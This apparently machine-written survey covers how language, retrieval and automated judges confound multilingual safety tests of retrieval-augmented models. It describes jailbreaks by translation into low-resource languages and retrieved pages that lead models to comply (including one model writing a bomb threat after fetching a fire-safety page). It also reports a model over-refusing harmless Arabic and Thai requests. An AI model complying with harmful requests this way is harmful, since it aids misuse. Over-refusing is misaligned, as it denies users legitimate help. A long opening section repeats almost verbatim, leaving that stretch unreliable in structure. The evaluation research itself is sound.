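# Language and retrieval confounds in multilingual safety tests of retrieval-augmented models

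## Retrieval systems, low-resource languages and how safety is scored

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives documents from a search step before it answers. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do help desks that answer from a company's own files. Researchers test the safety of these models much as they test any language model, by sending requests the model should decline and counting how often it declines and how often it helps. Many of these tests cover several languages, because a model that declines a request in English may comply with it in Zulu.

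Retrieval makes it harder to compare a model's safety across languages. A collection may hold hundreds of pages on a subject in English and none in Igbo. If the model then gives no harmful answer in Igbo, it may have refused, or the search may have found no relevant pages. A count of harmful answers would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, evaluators can start by examining the parts of the system.

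### From request to score

Suppose a farmer asks a chat assistant in Swahili how dry maize must be before storage. The model can answer from what it learned in training or call a search tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, call this decision tool admission. If the model searches, it writes a query, which doesn't have to be in Swahili because the model can translate the question into English first.

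The query goes to the retriever, which ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match it. Some retrievers count shared words, so a Swahili query will mostly find Swahili text. Others convert the query and every document into lists of numbers and compare those, which lets a Swahili query match an English page on the same subject. Many systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the top results. The system then pastes the best few documents into the language model's context (the text it reads before it writes). For the farmer, these might be an English leaflet from an agricultural college and a Swahili news item about grain prices. The language model then writes its answer, usually in the language of the question.

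The request language, document language and response language can therefore differ. If only the leaflet is useful, for example, the model uses an English document to answer the farmer's Swahili request in Swahili. Nawal and colleagues varied each of the three languages separately. They also simplified retrieval by including a web address in every request in their main experiment, so the model either fetches that page or doesn't, with no search query or ranking involved.

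A safety test adds one more stage, a judge that reads the finished answer and labels it. The judge usually sees only that answer, so the label does not show whether the retriever found the right leaflet, or any leaflet.

### Refusals, harm and the judge

The refusal rate is the share of scored answers in which the model declines, and the harm rate is the share that the judge labels harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%, though people often assume they do. Out of 100 answers to harmful requests, a model might give 12 harmful answers and 50 refusals. The other 38 might be general remarks on the topic, answers to a different question, or the same phrase repeated over and over. Reporting only the harm rate groups these 38 with the refusals and in effect counts all 88 as safe.

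The harm rate also depends on which requests are counted. Nawal and colleagues count only requests for which the model fetched the page and the judge returned a usable label. If a model fetches the page for 50 of 100 requests and gives ten harmful answers, all among those 50, the harm rate is 20% of the fetched requests but 10% of all requests.

Few research teams can pay people to read thousands of harmful answers in Lao, so most use an automated judge, a second language model with written instructions for labelling. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from one to five and counted three and above as harmful. The practice dates back to at least 2023, when Wang, Tu and colleagues, in *All Languages Matter*, translated every answer into English and asked ChatGPT whether it was safe, yes or no. Three annotators checked 1,400 of these verdicts and found 88.5% correct. Wang and colleagues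 also tried GPT-4 as the judge and examined 100 answers on which the two models disagreed. ChatGPT was right on 76 of them, while GPT-4 had flagged 70 safe answers as unsafe. The choice of judge alone can therefore change the measured harm rate, and judges make errors more often in some languages than in others.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text on the public web and in training data, and a low-resource language has little. The cutoff is a matter of convention. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095%, and isiXhosa makes up 0.0007%. Nawal and colleagues classify languages by how much text they have in mC4, a multilingual collection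 of web text. They count Chinese and Hindi as higher-resource, and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole as lower-resource.

Both measures describe the web, which can differ considerably from a given model's training data. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese, high-resource by any web count, made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 2. The number of speakers does not determine the category either, since Bengali has some 230 million native speakers and is usually classed as low-resource. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish between shortages of data, of benchmarks made for the language, and of institutions able to make those benchmarks, and a language can have one of these shortages without another.

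The data shortage probably affects a retrieval system twice, because the web text missing from the model's training data in that language is also missing from the collection the retriever searches.

### Confounds

A confound is a factor that changes along with the thing being compared and affects the result even when the thing itself is no different. If one driver uses less fuel than another, but she lives in flat country and he lives in the hills, the road is a confound. We can't tell much about how they drive from their fuel bills until both take the same road.

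In multilingual testing, differences in scores can reflect how hard the test data is in each language. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared competition in hate-speech detection that covered Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo had the fewest resources of the four, but its best system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.85, against 0.81 for the best English system. The competition's analysts attributed this partly to the test data. Annotators had agreed with each other far more often on the Bodo items, and the items were easier. The two scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that hate-speech detection works better in Bodo than in English.

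### Safety across languages when nothing is retrieved

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that they got past its safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Also around 2023, Deng and colleagues found that harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

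In the same year, Wang and colleagues built the XSafety benchmark, which has 2,800 items, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Professional translators checked the items in ten widely spoken languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English items and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages, with Bengali at 37.4%. The other three models also did worse outside English, and Vicuna, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the Bengali items. The judge that scored the answers was wrong about one in nine of them, which casts some doubt on the smaller gaps between languages but little on ChatGPT's gap between English and Bengali.

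These numbers describe models that almost nobody uses now. Marx and Dunaiski repeated the basic experiment with seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated an existing set of harmful requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, kept the 47 with the best translations, and read every answer themselves. Only DeepSeek exceeded 10% harmful answers, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English still had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences were small, and DeepSeek's isiZulu rate represents only about eight of the 47 answers.

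The researchers labelled each answer harmful, harmless or unrelated (nonsense or a reply to some other question). With these three labels, the results differed clearly by language (p < 0.001). When the researchers merged harmless and unrelated answers, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.089). Language had mostly changed how often the models gave unrelated answers, so a study with only two labels would have missed the main effect in these data. A p-value of 0.089 from such a small test does not show that harm is equal across languages, and newer models may behave differently.

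In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did not trust counts of model answers in such languages at all, so they examined the models' hidden states instead. They used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal translation of each prompt and also rewrote the prompt to fit local life, which gave two versions. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers the model holds at a given layer after reading the last word.

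Subtract the average state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful English ones, and the result is a direction, $r_{en}$, which earlier work had linked to refusal. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_{\ell}$. Oppong and colleagues then computed how much of the English direction the other language keeps:

$$\text{retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

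A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in Hausa push the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero would mean no push in that direction, and a negative value means a push in the opposite direction. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, eleven of the twelve model-language pairs were below 10%, and six of the twelve were negative with the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%, and the local rewriting barely changed that figure.

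A model could refuse without relying on the English direction, so the formula does not show that the models refuse less than a tenth as often. Oppong and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. They also computed the probability that a model would produce one of a set of stock refusal phrases, which averaged about 1%. That measure misses refusals worded differently, and the breakdown by language has no English row for comparison. I would give more weight to what native speakers found when they read the outputs. Mistral gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so it had evidently understood that request. Elsewhere the models repeated themselves, copied the prompt or drifted into a third language, and one inserted Bible verses into its Twi. Scoring only for harm would class most of these failures as "not harmful".

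## Retrieval systems, low-resource languages and how safety is scored

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives documents from a search step before it answers. Examples include chat assistants that search the web and help desks that answer from a company's files. Researchers test the safety of these models much as they test any language model, by sending requests the model should decline and counting how often it declines and how often it helps. Many of these tests cover several languages because a model that declines a request in English may comply with it in Zulu.

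Retrieval makes safety results harder to compare across languages. A collection may hold hundreds of pages on a subject in English and none in Igbo. If the model then gives no harmful answer in Igbo, it may have refused, or it may have lacked the information to answer. A count of harmful answers is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them starts with examining each part of the system.

### From request to score

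Suppose a farmer asks a chat assistant in Swahili how dry maize must be before storage. The model can answer from its training or call a search tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) call this decision "tool admission" in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. If the model searches, it can write the query in Swahili or translate the question into English first.

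The query goes to the retriever, which ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match it. Some retrievers count shared words, so a Swahili query mostly finds Swahili text. Others convert the query and every document into long lists of numbers and compare those, so a Swahili query can match an English page on the same subject. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the top results. The system then adds the best few documents to the model's context (the text it reads before it writes). For the farmer, these might be an English leaflet from an agricultural college and a Swahili news item about grain prices. The model then answers, usually in the language of the question.

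Each case therefore has a request language, a document language and a response language, and these can differ. If only the leaflet is useful, the farmer's request is in Swahili, the document is in English and the response is in Swahili. Nawal and colleagues varied each language separately. They also shortened the retrieval chain by including a web address in every request in their main experiment. The model either fetches that page or does not, with no query or ranking involved.

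A safety test adds a judge that reads the finished answer and labels it. The label does not show whether the system retrieved the right document, or any document at all.

### Refusals, harm and the judge

The refusal rate is the share of scored answers in which the model declines. The harm rate is the share that the judge labels harmful. The two need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Out of 100 answers to harmful requests, a model might give 12 harmful ones and 50 refusals. The other 38 might be a few general remarks on the topic, an answer to a different question, or the same phrase repeated. Reporting only the harm rate groups these 38 with the refusals and, in effect, counts all 88 as safe.

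The harm rate also depends on which requests are counted. Nawal and colleagues count only those for which the model fetched the page and the judge returned a usable label. If a model fetches the page for 50 of 100 requests and gives ten harmful answers, the harm rate is 20% over the fetched requests and 10% over all requests.

Few studies can pay people to read thousands of harmful answers in Lao, so many rely on an automated judge, a second language model given written labelling instructions. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer on a five-point scale and counted three and above as harmful. The practice goes back at least to *All Languages Matter* (2023), in which Wang, Tu and colleagues translated the answers into English and asked ChatGPT whether each was safe, yes or no. Three annotators checked 1,400 of these verdicts and found 88.5% correct. Wang and colleagues also tried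 GPT-4 as the judge and examined 100 answers on which the two models disagreed. ChatGPT was right on 76, while GPT-4 had flagged 70 safe answers as unsafe. The choice of judge alone can therefore change the measured harm rate, and judges do not err equally often in every language.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text on the public web and in training data, while a low-resource language has little. The cutoff is a convention. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) defines a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of the archive, and isiXhosa makes up 0.0007%. Nawal and colleagues classify languages by how much text they have in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text. They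 count Chinese and Hindi as higher-resource, and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole as lower-resource.

Both measures describe the web, and a given model's training data can be quite different. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese, though plentiful on the web, made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 2. A language can also have many speakers and still be classed as low-resource, as Bengali usually is, with some 230 million native speakers. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish three shortages that don't always occur together: of data, of benchmarks made for the language, and of institutions able to make them.

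In a retrieval system, a shortage of web text in a language probably affects both the model and the retrieval, because text missing from the model's training data is also missing from any document collection drawn from the same web.

### Confounds

A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing being compared and changes the result even when the thing itself is no different. Suppose one driver uses less fuel than another, but she lives in flat country and he lives in the hills. The road is a confound, and we can't learn much about how they drive from their fuel use until both take the same road.

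Multilingual tests can be harder in some languages than in others. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared competition in hate-speech detection that covered Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo had the fewest resources, but its best system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.85, against 0.81 for the best English system. The competition's analysts attributed this partly to the test data, since the Bodo items were easier and annotators had agreed on them far more often. Someone who saw only the two scores might have concluded that hate-speech detection works better in Bodo than in English.

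### Safety across languages when nothing is retrieved

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. The translated requests got past its safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the summary in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). Around the same time, Deng and colleagues found harmful output about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

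Wang and colleagues built the XSafety benchmark in the same year. It has 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages, with 200 items for each of 14 safety issues. Professional translators checked the translations. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English items and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages, with Bengali at 37.4%. The other three models also gave more unsafe answers outside English, and Vicuna, an open model, reached 81.6% in Bengali. The judge was wrong about one answer in nine, so the smaller gaps between languages are somewhat doubtful, but ChatGPT's gap between English and Bengali is much less so.

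These numbers describe models that have long since been replaced. Marx and Dunaiski repeated the basic experiment with seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated an existing set of harmful requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, kept the 47 with the best translations, and labelled every answer by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave more than 10% harmful answers, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model still had its lowest rate in English, but with 47 requests, the isiZulu figure represents only about eight answers.

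Marx and Dunaiski sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and unrelated, where unrelated included nonsense and replies to some other question. The labels differed significantly between languages (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant when harmless and unrelated were merged into a single "not harmful" label (p = 0.089). Language had mostly affected how often the models gave unrelated answers, which a study with only two labels would have missed. The test was small, so a p-value of 0.089 does not show that harm is equal across languages, and newer models may behave differently.

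Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, distrusted automated judges in such languages and examined the model's internal states instead. They used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal translation of each prompt and rewrote a second version to fit local life. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds at a given layer after reading the last token.

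Subtract the average state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful English ones, and the result is a direction, $r_{en}$, which earlier work had linked to refusal. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_{\ell}$. Oppong and colleagues then computed how much of the English direction the other language keeps:

$$\text{retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

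A value of 100% would mean that harmful Hausa prompts push the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero would mean no push in that direction, and a negative value means a push in the opposite direction. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, eleven of the twelve model-language pairs were below 10%, and six of the twelve were negative with the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%, and the local rewriting hardly changed that figure.

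The formula does not measure how often the models refuse, so this result does not show that they refuse less than a tenth as often. A model could refuse through a mechanism that does not involve the English direction, and Oppong and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. They also computed the probability that a model would produce one of a set of stock refusal phrases, which averaged about 1%. That figure excludes refusals worded differently, and the breakdown by language has no English row for comparison. Native speakers' findings from reading the outputs are easier to interpret. Mistral gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so it had evidently understood that request. In other outputs, the models repeated themselves, copied the prompt or drifted into a third language, and one model inserted Bible verses into its Twi text. A harm count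 would classify most of those outputs as "not harmful".

The results from the commercial and open models are broadly consistent. In a small test, simple translation no longer worked well as an attack on commercial models, while small open models with no safety training in African languages showed little sign of safe behaviour in those languages. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records, and conclude that English safety training transfers poorly to languages with little pretraining data. Some of those studies complicate this conclusion. One found that models are both less safe and less reliable at following instructions in low-resource languages. Another, on twelve Indic languages, found that a strict answer format increased refusals without stopping the attacks.

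A low harm rate doesn't always mean good judgement. In one benchmark that Mustafa and Wu review, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as dangerous.

### Whether search was on

None of the studies by Wang and colleagues, Marx and Dunaiski, or Oppong and colleagues describes a search step. The models received only a prompt. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to deployed products. It tested 13 guardrails (filters that flag harmful text) on the same 1,341 texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but the filters labelled fixed texts and did not search for anything either.

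Reviews of the field have not recorded the search setting. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, on nine dimensions, including native authorship of the data and the handling of harmless requests. None covers retrieval or tool use, and only one of the 27 safety benchmarks reports validation in a production setting. Lemofouet and colleagues organise their review around alignment methods, risks, benchmarks and transfer between languages, but not retrieval. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, name the supply of datasets and bias in evaluation among the field's problems.

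Developers publish their own scores in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one chapter on harmful requests and another on agentic safety, which covers misuse of coding and computer-use agents. The capabilities chapter covers agentic search and multilingual performance, the latter with two capability tests. No heading combines harmful requests, several languages and search, but this is weak evidence that no such test was run, because a test can use a search tool without this appearing in its title. According to the summary, the same model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, so the setup affects the results. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported harmless-response rates on single harmful requests for Claude Opus 5.

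The multilingual safety scores whose test design is known come from tests with search off. For other scores, the search setting is often not reported, and readers should probably assume search was off when it isn't mentioned. An exception is the work of Nawal and colleagues, who tested ten models in seven languages with a fetched page in the context.

### Twelve per cent and twenty per cent

With search turned on, a model might score 12% harm in Swahili and 20% in English on the same requests. The usual interpretation, discussed first below, is that the model is safer in Swahili.

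- The model refused more of the Swahili requests because they were harmful.
- The translations lost some of the harmful meaning, so the two lists were not really the same.
- The model called the search tool for a different share of the requests, or for different requests.
- No document in the collection answered the request in Swahili.
- A suitable Swahili document existed, and the retriever ranked other documents above it.
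- The same content reached the model in both cases, but the language of the document or of the answer changed what the model did with it.
- The model declined because the documents did not contain the answer, or because of trouble with Swahili.
- The model went along with the request and produced something too vague, mistaken or garbled to use.
- The judge took harmful Swahili answers for harmless ones, or harmless English answers for harmful ones.

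## How retrieved text changes refusals within one language

A missing document or a poor ranking could explain the lower Swahili score only if the documents a model sees affect how it handles harmful requests. Researchers have tested this by keeping the language as English and changing only the documents. One open model gave out the harmful information for 91% of requests with one kind of document in its context, and for 1% with another.

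### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In 2025, An, Zhang and Dredze put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, once without documents and once with passages from English Wikipedia. They found the passages with BM25, a standard retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them.

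Unsafe documents cannot explain all of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, because 94.7% of the document sets were safe. Even if the other 5.3% had all led to unsafe answers, the model would still have answered 3.9% of the questions (roughly 220) unsafely with only safe documents in its context. According to *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), An and colleagues suspected that harmless passages can trigger the recall of harmful information from training.

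Some of the safe documents may also have contained the answers. An encyclopedia article about a wartime bomb is harmless to nearly everyone but may list what the bomb was made of. Counting safe documents doesn't show whether the model copied from such an article or relied on what it learned in training.

Gemma-7B seemed to stay safe when given documents, but it was also bad at using them. On harmless questions, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. A model that often fails to find a harmless fact in a passage will often fail to find a dangerous one too, so Gemma-7B's low harm score partly reflects its poor use of documents. A model that processes English well and Lao badly could seem safer in Lao for the same reason.

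### Four sets of documents for the same question

Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the models documents directly instead of using a retriever, so that a poor search could not make a model look safe. To build the benchmark, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and write questions that each article could answer. For every question, Claude also recorded the passage containing the answer and summarised what an unsafe reply would contain. This produced 987 questions in 20 categories of harm, and nearly a third of the questions were about explosives. The experiments used a balanced subset of 346 questions, with at most 20 per category.

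Each question appears in four conditions:

- No documents: the model receives only the question.
- Oracle: the model receives one document that contains at least part of the answer.
- On-topic: the model receives two or three documents on the same subject that do not answer the question. For a question about a roadside bomb, one of these is an article on blast walls.
- Random: the model receives up to three harmless documents on unrelated subjects, such as arboretums.

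GPT-4.1-mini checked the oracle and on-topic documents. The researchers kept a question only if the oracle document answered it at least partly and the on-topic documents did not. In the balanced subset, 200 oracle documents answered the question in full and 146 in part.

The table below shows accuracy for five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The harmless questions come from MIRAGE, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented models. For the harmful questions, Claude Opus 4.7 compared each reply with the summary of the unsafe answer, and a reply counted as accurate if it gave the specific information requested. High accuracy is good in the first two columns of figures and bad in the other four.

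| Model | Harmless, oracle | Harmless, no documents | Harmful, oracle | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 4.2% | 90.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 3.6% | 82.9% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 5.3% | 74.9% | 25.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 4.5% | 41.3% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
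| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 9.6% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 3.2% |

All five models used documents well on harmless questions, so poor reading doesn't explain their refusals, though it might explain Gemma-7B's. On harmful questions, the oracle document raised accuracy for every model. Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.4% to 41.3%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 15.9% to 82.9%.

In the oracle condition, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (correlation −0.70). Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the models that were best at using documents to give out the most harmful information. With only five models, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.19).

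Because accuracy is not quite the same as harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser also ran three automated safety judges and counted an answer as harmful if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the judges did not flag some answers that gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes. Harm rates were still highest in the oracle condition and lowest in the random condition for every model.

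A model's score without documents only roughly predicted its score with them. Phi-4-14B had the lowest judged harm with and without documents, which agrees with An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. However, Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but the least safe with an oracle document.

An English search might return an oracle document while a Swahili search returns only on-topic ones. Ministral's accuracy on harmful questions would then be 90.7% in English and 18.8% in Swahili, even if it handled the two languages identically. Someone who saw only the answers would probably conclude that the model was much safer in Swahili. Testing all four conditions in both languages would separate the effect of the documents from that of the language.

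### Safety refusals and information refusals

The random condition has the lowest harm, probably because the model searches the documents for an answer and responds that they don't contain one. Unrelated articles about arboretums are unlikely to make a model more careful. Declining because the documents don't contain the answer is an information refusal, whereas declining because the request is harmful is a safety refusal.

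In one example, Phi-4 was asked what method a particular text describes for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined because the request was dangerous. With random documents about gardening, it declined because the documents did not mention the text or the method. Both replies count equally toward a refusal rate, but only the first shows that the model objected to the request. The second doesn't show whether the model would answer if it were given the right document.

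An oracle document removes most of this uncertainty because it gives the model at least part of the answer. Information refusals were generally more common with on-topic documents than with oracle documents, and more common still with random ones, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser had predicted.

The prompt contributed to this pattern. In the three conditions with documents, the instruction was to answer using only those documents, while without documents it was to use only the model's own knowledge. A model that follows the first instruction has to decline when its documents are irrelevant, even if it would have answered from memory. Gemma-3-12B's drop from 25.7% accuracy without documents to 2.0% with random ones therefore reflects both the documents and the instruction. A deployed assistant that can also use its own knowledge might behave differently.

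Sorting refusals by reason also introduces errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the 4,065 refusals among the 6,920 answers from the five models and four conditions. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed with Claude on about 85%. In almost all the disagreements, they thought the answer was not a refusal. Phi-4, for instance, might apologise for lacking access to a document, offer some general insights, and then answer the question. Claude labelled such answers information refusals, so the information-refusal count includes some answers that complied.

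Some answers gave both missing information and safety as reasons for refusing. One Gemma-3 answer, for example, noted that the documents lacked the information and also described the request as unethical. Claude labeled this answer "other", even though it was also a safety refusal. Evaluators could allow two labels for such answers so that the safety refusal is still counted.

### The relevance and stance of a page

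One page about a crime may warn readers against it, while another page about the same crime explains how to commit it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They also wrote *Disentangling Language Effects*, but the pages in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* are all in English.

HarmURLBench contains 1,405 web pages found by searching for material related to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark. GPT-4 scored each page from one to five for relevance and for stance. A page with stance one opposes the request, for example by giving safety warnings, and a page with stance five provides what the request asks for. The dataset includes only pages with a relevance of at least three, and at most one page per stance level for each request.

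Their experimental framework, AgentREVEAL, fixes the page in advance, as their language study did. In the main condition, the model receives a harmful request with a web address, calls a tool that returns a stored copy of the page, and answers. GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had an average harm score of 1.80 without a page. This rose to 2.25 with pages at stance one, about 2.7 at stances two to four, and 2.91 at stance five. The share of answers scoring three or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with pages, across all stances.

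The most surprising result is the increase at stance one, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no retrieved page, but wrote one in full after fetching a fire-safety page. The page explained how to evacuate a building and record a bomb threat, and contained no example threat to copy.

Nawal and colleagues describe the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 as a 25% increase, but the difference of 0.45 points is easier to interpret because the scale starts at one. The increase also varied a lot between models. It averaged about 0.70 points for the four versions of Qwen2.5 and 0.20 for the other four models. Gemma-3-12B scored slightly lower with an opposing page than with none.

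The estimates for individual models are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval lies above zero for five of the eight models, and some intervals don't match the reported averages. For Qwen2.5-32B, the averages differ by +0.18, which is outside the reported interval of −0.38 to +0.01.

Relevance had a clearer effect. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with off-topic ones, the average score fell from 2.66 across all stances to 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. The off-topic pages covered cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some gave instructions. A page about one kind of wrongdoing apparently did little to make the models help with another.

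The way a page reached the model also mattered. The average was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.47 when the same text was already in the prompt. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the page after a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fetching conditions to a "commitment bias", meaning a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request it has already acted on. A fair comparison between languages would need to keep both the page and the delivery method constant.

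Search systems often give models extracts or summaries instead of whole pages. Giving six of the models only the five passages that best matched the request hardly changed their harm scores. Summaries reduced the average increase over the no-page condition from 0.92 to 0.58 points. Comparing an English summary with a full page in another language would therefore mix the effect of language with the effect of summarizing.

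Nawal and colleagues could compare delivery methods using the same page, but comparing stances required different pages, which also vary in length, wording and authority. The rise from stance one to stance five may partly reflect those differences.

### What causes the increase

Researchers disagree about why retrieval makes models less safe. If unsafe content in the documents is the cause, harmful responses should increase when a document contains the answer. If on-topic text prompts the model to use what it already knows, on-topic documents should increase them even without the answer. If retrieval itself is the cause, even irrelevant documents should increase them.

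Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieval itself makes models less safe. Their paper, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, appeared at NeurIPS as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with and without access to Wikipedia or web search. On the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for refusals, access to Wikipedia lowered every model's refusal rate. Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell from 96% to 68%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 96% to 85%.

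Yu and colleagues varied how much text Llama-3.2-3B retrieved and how accurate its search was. Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving up to ten documents at each of four search steps added little. Better search queries raised the share of relevant documents found among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%, but they did not make the model less safe, and on several measures it was slightly safer. Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text changes the model's behaviour, regardless of the amount of text or the accuracy of the search.

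The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it had no condition with deliberately irrelevant documents. The search-quality figures also come from HoVer, a dataset of factual claims to verify, so they don't measure how often the search found relevant pages for the harmful requests. A single relevant document may be enough to lower refusals, in which case adding nine more would make little difference.

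Turning on retrieval also changed the software and instructions around the model. Yu and colleagues built two web agents with different software. Qwen2.5-3B refused 55% of the XSTest prompts in one and 82% in the other. Both agents used the DuckDuckGo search engine, so much of the difference probably comes from how each one searches and the instructions it gives the model. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may override safety training.

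Adding a safety instruction to the Wikipedia agent raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 86% to 97%, almost the 98% it had without retrieval, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76%. Neither result isolates the effect of the retrieved documents, because the instruction applied to both writing the query and checking the answer.

In RAG-Safety-Bench, harm was lowest in the random-document condition for every model, which is some evidence that retrieval itself is not to blame. But the instruction to use only the documents would have reduced harm anyway. The condition is also not a good test of whether long contexts weaken refusals, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest it is. In their example question, the random documents total about 8,300 characters, while the on-topic ones total about 33,900.

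A smaller experiment by Nawal and colleagues avoids the problem with the instruction. Six models first fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles, then received the harmful request in the next turn, with no mention of the article. Their average harm score was 1.74, compared with 1.80 without the article. The two averages cover slightly different sets of requests, but the models did not become noticeably more harmful after calling a tool and reading a page. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that retrieval itself makes models more harmful.

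There is strong evidence that a document with the answer increases harm. In RAG-Safety-Bench, the oracle condition had the highest judged harm for all five models. Filtering out unsafe documents is an incomplete fix because safety filters miss many of them. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe text, on the pages they had collected. It flagged only 39.4% of those that directly answered the harmful request. Some of the "safe" documents in An and colleagues' study may also have contained such answers.

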